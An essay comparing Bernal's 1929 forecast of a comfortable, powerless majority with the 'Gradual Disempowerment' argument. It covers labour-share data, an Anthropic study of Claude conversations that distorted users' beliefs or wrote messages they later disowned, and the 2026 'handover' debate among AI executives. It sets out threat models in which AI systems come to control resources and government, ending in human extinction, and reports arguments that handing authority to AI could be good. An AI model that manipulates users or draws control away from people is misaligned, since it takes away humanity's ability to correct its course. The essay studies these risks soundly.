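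Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. "Gradual Disempowerment" follows the sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that this dependence helped push states to become more responsive to their citizens. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." The paper points to states that live on oil revenue instead of taxes and can therefore ignore their citizens more easily. A government that taxed AI companies and automated its police would be in a similar position, and it would have no human officers who could refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

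The comparison with oil states has limits. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can survive a windfall. But Norway still needs its workers and taxes them, and an economy run by AI might do neither.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can do harm as easily as it can correct a failing institution. Voters could make the state protect wages, but firms that gain from replacing workers could also use their profits to shape laws and public attitudes, as tobacco companies did for decades. Even a sensible remedy may only move the problem. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people no longer depend on finding work, but they rely instead on a government that no longer needs them.

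### Richer, with less influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep or increase their wealth but lose their share of influence. In absolute disempowerment, they lose so much influence that they struggle to meet basic needs, even though the economy looks rich.

An invented example shows how one could lead to the other. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, with 60 going to people as income and the rest to machinery and buildings. It then grows to 10,000 units a year, while human income doubles to 120.

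| | At the start | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the economy | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Human income | 60 | 120 | 120 |
| Human share | 60% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Cost of necessities | 30 | 30 | 150 |
| Income left over | 30 | 90 | −30 |

If the population stays the same, people in the middle column are on average twice as rich as before. But producers now have little reason to consider them, because 98.8 per cent of output goes elsewhere. At 5 per cent annual growth, the change would take about 94 years. Human income would rise by about 0.7 per cent a year throughout, and no household's income would fall.

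The last column differs only in the price of necessities. If AI companies and their machines bid up the price of land and energy until necessities cost five times as much, an income of 120 no longer covers them. Duvenaud told Wiblin that the comfortable period might last a long time, and that the frightening part would begin when the machine economy had doubled enough times to run short of some basic resource.

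Share of income is only a rough measure of influence. People with 1.2 per cent of income could still hold all the votes, and a law could reserve land for them whatever the machines would pay for it. They could also own the machines, and then the profits would be human income and the share would not fall. When Wiblin raised the point about ownership, Duvenaud gave the example of the English aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. He admitted that he had no decisive argument against humans keeping a small income for ever. The example shows that ownership can be a poor guide to who gains from a new economy, but English landowners did not own the factories, whereas people today do own the AI companies.

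Relative disempowerment can also happen in culture and politics. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future of human culture with Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more expressive than ever but have little influence on the states around them. In politics, crime might fall and public services might improve while elections continued but decided less and less.

### Five links in Bernal's account

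Bernal also thought that the powerful needed other people and that this restrained them. His scientists relied on outsiders for labour and talent and felt loyal to them, though he expected both ties to weaken. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a similar loyalty in human soldiers and officials, who may refuse to act against their own people. But Bernal considered only how these ties kept scientists from separating from everyone else. He did not ask why the scientists would go on feeding people they no longer needed. His "food and comfort machine" keeps running, perhaps because he assumed that plenty would make it easy to sustain, which Kulveit and colleagues consider an unsafe assumption.

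The accounts are closest on delegation. Bernal's committees become sovereign while officially still only giving advice. In Kulveit and colleagues, politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is, until people are sovereign only in name. Duvenaud told Wiblin that voters would probably feel better represented at first, because good politicians already rely on advisers and machine advisers could be very good. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests why the process might be irreversible. Institutions come to see human judgement as a harmful delay and hand over more decisions, and the people who used to make them lose the expertise to challenge them. Bernal similarly expected outsiders to become less and less able to judge what scientists were doing. The argument is plausible, and Russell had already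 made part of it about central bankers, but none of these writers measures how quickly people lose the ability to check their advisers.

Contentment hides the change in both accounts. Kulveit and colleagues expect economic growth to mask the loss of influence, and imagine that entertainment and pleasant drugs might stay cheap even if necessities did not. *Memetic Capture* (2026) adds that people judge changes in their culture by preferences that the culture gave them, so a change driven by AI might feel to them like a change in their own tastes. They might never feel the loss that would make them resist. This would produce Bernal's "appearance of perfect freedom" without any ruler having designed it. The idea is very hard to test, because neither people who have lost something without knowing it nor people who are simply satisfied would complain.

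The match is weaker on late recognition. Bernal's majority doesn't understand what is happening until it is too late, whereas the people in *Gradual Disempowerment* might understand in time and still be unable to stop it. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he expects politicians to campaign on protecting human jobs and to disappoint their voters every time, because competition leaves them no workable way to slow automation. Better information could save Bernal's majority, but Duvenaud's voters would also need other countries to cooperate.

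Both accounts include a harsher ending in which the number of ordinary people falls. Bernal's altered humans reduce the unaltered "in self-defense" if the two have to share a world. Kulveit and colleagues think the decline could happen without anyone deciding on it, because people may be unable to afford land, energy and food, and that it could end in extinction. Duvenaud gave Wiblin an example closer to Bernal's version, in which a family living happily on an acre of land might come to seem "criminally decadent" to a government that could use the same acre to run millions of virtual beings. The family would not have threatened anyone, but the government would object to the room it took up, as Bernal's altered humans do with the unaltered.

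### A ruling elite and an escape into space

In Bernal's essay, some human beings keep power and change themselves, whereas in *Gradual Disempowerment* company directors and ministers eventually lose control along with everyone else. In the interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud compared them to kings who once had absolute power and became figureheads. Bernal's picture is therefore closer to another worry about AI, that a small group of people will use it to rule the rest, which Kulveit and colleagues mention but treat as a separate problem. Bernal's rulers also remember decades of ordinary life, which gives them some basis for understanding the people below them. AI systems have learnt from what people wrote, but have never lived as people.

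Bernal's elite deliberately keeps the majority docile. Gradual disempowerment by AI requires no such plan, because each firm, government and customer has a good immediate reason to use a better machine. The early stages of Bernal's story are closer to the AI case, since his scientists drift towards a split they never chose. They start to control the majority deliberately only after they have gained power.

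Competition also matters much less in Bernal's account. He mentions no rivals to his scientific state, so its rulers could decide to stop advancing, as Huxley's do, without losing to anyone. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, a firm or country that stopped alone would lose to the others. Goodwill among leaders would therefore help much less against gradual disempowerment than it would in Bernal's state. An agreement among the competitors would help more, though Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

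Perhaps the greatest practical difference is space. Bernal's altered humans can leave the whole Earth to the others and lose almost nothing. The AI economy in *Gradual Disempowerment* grows where people live, and its power stations and computing centres need some of the same land and energy. Duvenaud did suggest to Wiblin that the Earth might become a "nature preserve", but as one option people could choose if they were still in charge. Such a preserve might look much like Bernal's zoo, though in the zoo somebody else has made the choice.

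### Do employers need people less?

If employers needed people less, workers would probably receive a smaller share of income. Workers' share has fallen in the United States. For businesses outside farming, it was 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, reports that this share peaked at 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960 and has mostly stayed between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, reports that it was 63.9 per cent at the start of 2000 and that the latest figure is the lowest since the series began in 1947.

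The share has therefore fallen by about eleven percentage points since 2000, mostly before chatbots such as ChatGPT existed. AI may have contributed to the latest decline, of almost a point in a single quarter, but it cannot explain the trend. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) quotes Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, as saying in November 2026 that there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers so far. Barr noted some evidence that AI was adding jobs, but also signs that it was replacing younger and less experienced workers in some sectors.

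A broader measure is also very low. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that pay and benefits made up less than half of gross domestic income, and that 2026 could be the first full year since 1929 in which they did. This number doesn't continue the fall from 52.8 per cent, because it measures workers' pay against the income of the entire economy. Kulveit and colleagues use another series when they write that labour's share of American output has stayed around 60 per cent for more than a century.

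None of these figures measures how much employers need people. A firm whose workers have lost bargaining power may pay them less and still be unable to operate without them. A falling labour share also doesn't mean that humans as a whole receive less, because the profits still go to human shareholders. Kulveit and colleagues recognize this problem and propose measuring AI's share of output separately from both labour and capital, as well as the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make. For now the statistics are moving in the direction one would expect from their argument, but mostly for reasons unrelated to AI.

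### What people like in a conversation with Claude

The evidence on contentment is more direct, though it concerns individuals rather than societies. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude from one week in December 2025. The authors work at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group. Two of them, Douglas and Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the study is not an independent check on that paper's ideas.

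Sharma and colleagues count a person as disempowered in a given situation to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. People's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly looked for conversations that could have one of these effects. For example, Claude might confirm that a user was the target of a conspiracy, call a user's partner "toxic", or write every message for a user to send to a romantic interest. Claude models rated the conversations on a four-level scale, and on a test set more than 95 per cent of their ratings were within one level of a human's.

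About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) had severe potential to distort users' beliefs, and the other two kinds of severe case were rarer. With moderate cases included, the rate was about 8 per cent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but below 1 per cent in software development. The researchers also found signs of actual harm. Users had apparently taken on false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations (about 720) and acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent (about 270). Some users later said "it wasn't me" about messages they had sent but Claude had written.

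Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher proportion of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had adopted false beliefs. Users who had acted against their values gave ratings well below average, often because they regretted what they had done. People seem to have been pleased with Claude until they noticed some harm, which is roughly what Bernal expected of his majority. But Bernal's rulers impose docility on people, while these users often asked to be told what to think or do.

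Training models to seek user approval could make the problem worse. The researchers tested this with a preference model, which scores answers during training by how likely people are to prefer them. They used 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the highest-scoring answers made such replies neither much more nor much less common.

The ratings do not prove that people prefer to be disempowered. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a reply that left the decision to them. People who give ratings may also differ from those who don't. Disempowering conversations became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but this may reflect a change in who was giving feedback. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they would have missed any regret a user felt later. They also studied only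 Claude, so they would have missed any difference between companies.

Even a perfect version of the study could not measure humanity's share of power, because whether people are misled when they use Claude is separate from whether their country still depends on them. A person might use Claude with complete clarity in a country whose government no longer needed him. Sharma and colleagues suggest the two could be connected if teams of people and AI systems outcompete people working alone while producing work that doesn't reflect anyone's real values, but they have not yet shown that this happens.

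### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that accounts like this one portray people as far too passive. His main complaint is that the feedback in such scenarios only makes things worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that people have historically fought back. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over the use of AI.

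Jedlička expects something similar on a larger scale, with people whose living depends on AI on one side and people it has displaced on the other. The outcome might differ between the United States, Europe and China, which makes a single worldwide loss of influence less likely. He uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which the mere expectation of very powerful AI causes a reaction strong enough to redirect its development.

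Reuters reports that a voter backlash against the rapid construction of AI infrastructure helped decide the American midterm elections of November 2026. The criticism is still a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues. They do discuss protest and revolution, though mostly to explain why these might fail against automated police and surveillance. They also propose ways to strengthen human control, which would be pointless if they thought people could do nothing.

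Showing that people will resist also does not show that they will succeed. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. Strikes work because employers need the strikers. If implicit alignment is as important as Kulveit and colleagues believe, resistance will be most effective early, while people still have work to withhold. But that may also be when life is most comfortable and the reasons to resist are least obvious.

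Jedlička's paper dates from August 2026 and seems to have drawn no direct reply so far. Duvenaud had given Wiblin a kind of answer a year earlier, arguing that resistance could itself bring about the loss of freedom. If 30 or 40 per cent of people had no job and plenty of time to protest, he said, a state that let them protest would collapse. Governments would therefore restrict civil liberties, and would lose little by doing so because they no longer needed people to travel freely to work. This answers the charge that he leaves out conflict, but it assumes that the government wins. It also fits badly with *Memetic Capture*, in which people feel no loss and so have nothing to protest about. The two accounts could both be true only of different people or at different times.

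Bernal escapes Jedlička's criticism better than most. He puts a race between public revulsion and the mechanizers' power near the centre of his account, and allows that revulsion might win. But he ends the conflict rather conveniently, by making the majority docile and letting the scientists leave. He also treats opposition to science mostly as a public mood, with no unions, parties or rival governments, the kinds of organized groups that Jedlička thinks decide such conflicts.

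Bernal ends by asking whether people will turn away from the future they foresee, which comes close to the idea of a social singularity. If a forecast frightens enough people, they could prevent it from coming true.

### Resemblance and descent

These similarities do not show that Bernal influenced the modern accounts. Kulveit and colleagues do not mention him in their argument about the economy, culture and the state. They draw on economists who study automation, Tilly's work on the state and theories of how cultures evolve. Jedlička cites Butler among writers who imagined a backlash against machines, but not Bernal.

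Bernal's ideas could have reached AI researchers indirectly, through transhumanism or through writers such as Stapledon and Clarke who knew his work. This seems more likely for the mechanized body and the space colonies than for the comfortable majority, which most of his readers ignored. Unless somebody finds a clearer connection, it is safer to assume that Bernal and the AI researchers arrived at similar ideas separately. That makes their agreement about delegation more interesting, because Bernal had only human experts in mind.

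## Whether comfort without power would be a disaster

The people in Bernal's human zoo might be healthy, well fed and content. Anyone who still thinks this would be a disaster has to explain what these people lack. They would have no control over the future, they would not know why they lived as they did, and nothing would guarantee that their keepers would keep looking after them. People living comfortably under AI could also lack control and security, though they might know what had happened to them.

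### Control over the future

Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment "an enormous loss of human potential", even if nobody's life gets worse, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends of its own choosing. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines an existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020) as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would destroy that potential, but so would a permanent collapse of civilization or a bad state of affairs that people could never leave. Another philosopher, Nick Bostrom, introduced the concept in 2002, defining it to cover any outcome that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

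On this view, the size of a disaster depends mostly on what it prevents. A war that killed a billion people would be far worse for those alive at the time than a comfortable zoo. But if the survivors rebuilt, their descendants might have millions of years to do things nobody has yet thought of, while the descendants of the people in the zoo could do only what the keepers allowed.

Ord sorts permanent dystopias into three kinds by who wants them. In the first, nobody wants the outcome but people can't coordinate to escape it, which is roughly what Kulveit and colleagues describe. In the second, a small group forces the dystopia on everyone else. In the third, people choose it because they have misjudged it. Bernal's zoo resembles the last two, since the keepers impose the arrangement and the people inside like it only because they don't know its purpose.

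Whether the zoo counts as an existential catastrophe depends on whose potential matters. Bostrom's definition refers to intelligent life from Earth, and Ord notes that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agent that people bring into existence. Bernal's mechanized minds easily count as part of humanity in this sense because they began as people. If they go on exploring the universe, much of humanity's potential could survive in them, and only unaltered humanity would suffer the catastrophe. An AI civilization might also count, but that is much less certain. Kulveit and colleagues seem to use a narrower idea of potential, since they focus on what human beings can still choose.

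One participant in online discussions of gradual disempowerment has argued that it could be good if it happens peacefully. The participant uses Duvenaud's example of the aristocracy in the Industrial Revolution but draws the opposite lesson, since hardly anyone now regrets that aristocrats lost power. Because the whole economy was growing, an individual aristocrat could become richer while his class declined, and some became industrialists themselves. Most other people became much better off. The aristocrats might have kept power for a few more decades by blocking industry, but everyone else would have been worse off.

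The proponent then extends the argument to AI. If AI systems can have experiences and interests of their own, counting everyone's interests equally gives no reason to favour biological minds over digital ones. Parents don't consider it a disaster when their children grow up, pursue their own aims and eventually run the world. Humans could likewise share the future with AI systems, trade with them to mutual benefit, and perhaps become machine minds themselves. The proponent admits that this view is extremely unpopular, but suspects that eighteenth-century aristocrats would have disliked the equivalent argument just as much.

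The comparison with aristocrats leaves out that they lost power to other humans, in a society that still needed human work and whose laws still protected them. Another participant asked what people could offer in trade if machines did almost everything better. Economists would reply that trading with someone who is worse at everything can still be worthwhile if his time is cheap enough. But nothing ensures that his earnings will cover his food and rent. It is also unclear what a "peaceful and lawful" transition would mean once humans had no say in making or enforcing the laws.

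The argument also depends on AI systems having experiences, and nobody knows how to establish whether they do. If they have none, a busy and inventive machine civilization could contain nobody who benefits from it. This doubt is weaker for Bernal's mechanized minds, because they were conscious before their operations, but it returns once synthetic parts have replaced the last of the original brain.

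Even if the other minds do flourish, they don't need humans to be powerless. Parents who hand over the family business usually keep their own house and their right to vote. The argument is a good reason to think the future could go well without humans dominating it, but a much weaker reason to think humans could safely lose all influence.

The economist Tyler Cowen responded to *Gradual Disempowerment* by asking when humans were ever in control. Most people alive today have almost no effect on the course of history, and their great-grandchildren in a zoo would hardly notice the difference. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, answers Cowen in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He grants that no single body was ever in charge, but says that human preferences taken together have still shaped most of what happened. People could eventually change or replace institutions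 that failed them badly enough.

This ability to correct mistakes is probably the most valuable part of control, and people could keep it with only a small share of the world's wealth. Without it, they would depend on their guardians never making a serious mistake.

### The truth about their situation

Philosophers have long argued about whether a pleasant life is worse if it rests on false beliefs. Much of the argument concerns the experience machine, which Robert Nozick introduced in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes his 1989 version, in which the machine can give you any experience you like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. You would enter it for life and forget having done so. Friendly, trustworthy beings from another galaxy offer the machines to everyone, so you need not stay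 outside to help other people.

Most people refuse Nozick's offer. In a 2014 study by the philosopher Dan Weijers, 84 per cent of participants rejected the original version, and in 2018 Hindriks and Douven found that 71 per cent rejected a shorter one. Many philosophers concluded that contact with reality is good for people in itself. If so, hedonism about well-being must be false, since it holds that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. The people in Bernal's zoo could then be missing something valuable without feeling its absence.

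People might also refuse because they prefer whatever life they already have. To test this, De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the question. He asked students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had taken place inside an experience machine, and whether they would like to leave. There were three main versions, and Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, gives the number of students as 24 in each. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports the results:

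| What students heard about their real life | Chose to leave the machine |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They were in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They were a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

Even a life of wealth and art attracted only half the students. De Brigard concluded that people favour the status quo, so their refusal to enter Nozick's machine is poor evidence that they value reality. In a 2025 chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter*, he adds that risk aversion may play a part.

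The experiment had only 24 students in a group, so a result near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about twenty percentage points either way. The prison version mainly shows that people dislike prison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports only the 13 per cent figure, without mentioning the prison, which makes the reversal look far more dramatic than it was. The version with no details is a fairer comparison, and a slight majority in that version still chose reality.

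Later tests suggest that several things affect whether people choose an experience machine. In 2014 Weijers asked people to choose for a stranger who had already spent half their life in one, and 55 per cent chose the machine, about forty percentage points more than in Nozick's original scenario. Weijers attributed sixteen of those points to removing distracting details, twelve to choosing for a stranger, and twelve to the stranger's previous time in the machine.

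People may also value reality largely for the other people in it. In a further test, 42 per cent of 140 participants thought they should accept a permanent place in a machine. When Weijers told a separate group of 101 that their friends and family had all entered machines of their own, 68 per cent thought they should accept.

If that is right, Bernal's zoo would be much better than an experience machine. Its inhabitants really do have friends and children and write poems. They are wrong only about why their world is the way it is. But the zoo is worse in other ways. People choose to enter Nozick's machine, and its operators are trustworthy, whereas nobody asks the zoo's inhabitants for consent, and the keepers experiment on them.

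The philosopher Shelly Kagan's example of a deceived businessman is closer to the zoo. The businessman dies happy, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but they were all pretending for their own gain. Most people think his life went worse than one that felt the same but in which the love and respect were real. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply that this judgement may come from moral concerns, since the genuine life also does more good for others, rather than from a view about what is good for the businessman.

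In the zoo, the family's love would be genuine. A closer comparison would be a businessman who has a loving family but whose company psychologists secretly set up to study him. His marriage would be no less real, and much of his work might still be worthwhile, but he would have good reason to be angry if he found out.

De Brigard's students also learnt the truth before they chose, which Bernal's keepers never allow. If about half of the inhabitants would stay after hearing the truth, the keepers could tell them and let the rest leave, so De Brigard's experiment does not support keeping the secret. The false belief alone probably makes life in the zoo somewhat worse, but not disastrous. The greater danger is that people can't refuse an experiment they don't know about.

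Gradual disempowerment can happen without such a secret, but people might still stop understanding what is going on. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within five to twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore". There would still be clouds, trees and cats, but nobody would understand finance, politics or science. Kulveit and colleagues more harshly compare people to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. Unlike cattle, people would know that they didn't understand, and could demand explanations while someone still had a reason to give them.

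### Whether the comfort would last

Mowshowitz objects to a comfortable but powerless humanity mainly because he thinks it probably wouldn't survive for long. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he assumes that AI systems obey their users and don't conspire against anyone. Even so, he expects the competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe to put AI systems in control of most resources, until most people can't produce enough to justify the cost of keeping them alive.

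Cowen thought that rival AI systems would hold one another in check indefinitely. American and Chinese systems, for example, seem unlikely to join forces against humanity. Mowshowitz replied that a balance of power protects only those who have some power. Monkeys survive because many people want them to and can spare the resources, not because humans keep one another in check.

The monkeys show that a powerless species can survive on goodwill, but its position is insecure, because a person who wants to save a forest has to persuade others who would rather farm it. Mowshowitz accepts that a future run by AI need not be fatal, and that people might deliberately arrange one that was good for them. But he thinks this would be extremely hard, and that people who lost control by accident would have especially poor chances.

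People might live comfortably for a time between losing control and going extinct. Mowshowitz quotes a researcher known as Davidad, who estimated that an irreversible loss of control was one to five years away but human extinction was ten to twenty, partly because robotics is difficult. These numbers are guesses, but if they are roughly right, a life much like the one in Bernal's zoo could be a brief stage before extinction.

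The roboticist Hans Moravec was more hopeful. In his book *Robot* (1999), automated companies do the work and humans live on Earth in comfortable retirement, supported largely by taxes on the companies. Humans still make the laws, and the companies' machines have to obey them. Less restricted machine minds develop in space, and people who want to alter themselves beyond a certain point have to leave Earth. To the people who stay, Moravec's future would look a lot like Bernal's. But most of the minds in space began as machines rather than as people, as all of Bernal's did, and the humans on Earth know about the arrangement and formally control their part of it.

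Voters would have to keep that formal control over the companies they tax, even though the companies would be far more intelligent. Moravec relies on building obedience into the machines, which would work only if the designers did this correctly and nobody later weakened the obedience. The minds in space would not be bound to obey, so Earth would need either their goodwill or machines of its own powerful enough to deter them.

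Distance would help, as it does in Bernal's essay, but even a small risk adds up. If the arrangement had a one in a thousand chance of failing each year, it would have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century, but only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, the longest life Bernal gives a mechanized person. Its chance of lasting ten thousand years would be about one in 22,000. To be secure in the long run, the arrangement would have to become safer over time.

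Humanity is not very safe governing itself either. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Spread evenly, that is about 0.18 per cent a year, nearly twice the risk in the example, although Ord attributed most of it to AI. A wise and powerful guardian might protect people from war and disease better than they could protect themselves.

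The writer Scott Alexander has defended something like this. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes him as saying that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose the direction for itself and humanity. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that it was benevolent. This is the proposal's weak point, because people would have to be right about the AI before handing over power, and might be unable to take it back if they were wrong. Bernal's keepers would also be hard to vouch for because, although they were once human, he expects them to be able to change their own feelings.

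### The dispute of November 2026

People in the AI industry call such a transfer of power "handover", and in late 2026 they began to argue about it in public. In October Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace humans as the driving force in society. According to the Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people shared this view because they thought the outcome was inevitable, not because they thought it was good. In November he published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) and stated that the views were his own.

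Teslo had met the same attitude in San Francisco, where an employee of a large AI company told her that permanent disempowerment under a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but was much better than everyone dying. She objects that people would become "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilization they no longer directed, and can't see where most of humanity would have consented to it.

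On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in Axios that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. The article, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he had said that people would really want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In a 2024 essay he had described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. But he had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

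An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Executives at other companies had been criticizing the idea of handing control to AI, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Elon Musk repeated his view that superintelligence would make humans "like pet Labradors", which is close to the comparison Butler made in 1863.

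Amodei replied the same day. Castro reports in Newsweek that he called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He argued that even if an autocracy made decisions more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. He distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026) adds in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

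Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found Amodei's reply consistent with his other public statements and thought Axios had framed the issue uncharitably. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and pointed to more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

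Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is sensible, but it may be hard to maintain. Bernal's committees only give advice, but they end up governing. One AI system might draft a law, another estimate its effects and a third check whether officials were applying it correctly. Each would only be completing a task, yet the legislators might have little left to decide. Amodei does accept some limits. He said it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI to protect jobs, and that people should supervise AI systems that help build their successors.

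His rivals face the same difficulty, since they also sell systems that take over more and more human work. Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies know that handover is a bad solution but have nothing better to offer. He thinks every alternative is worse except not building superintelligent AI.

Supporters of handing over more decisions often argue that if self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less or not at all. That seems right for cars, partly because a city could go back to human drivers if accidents increased. But this would work only if the city still had the authority to take the cars off the road and enough people who knew how to drive.
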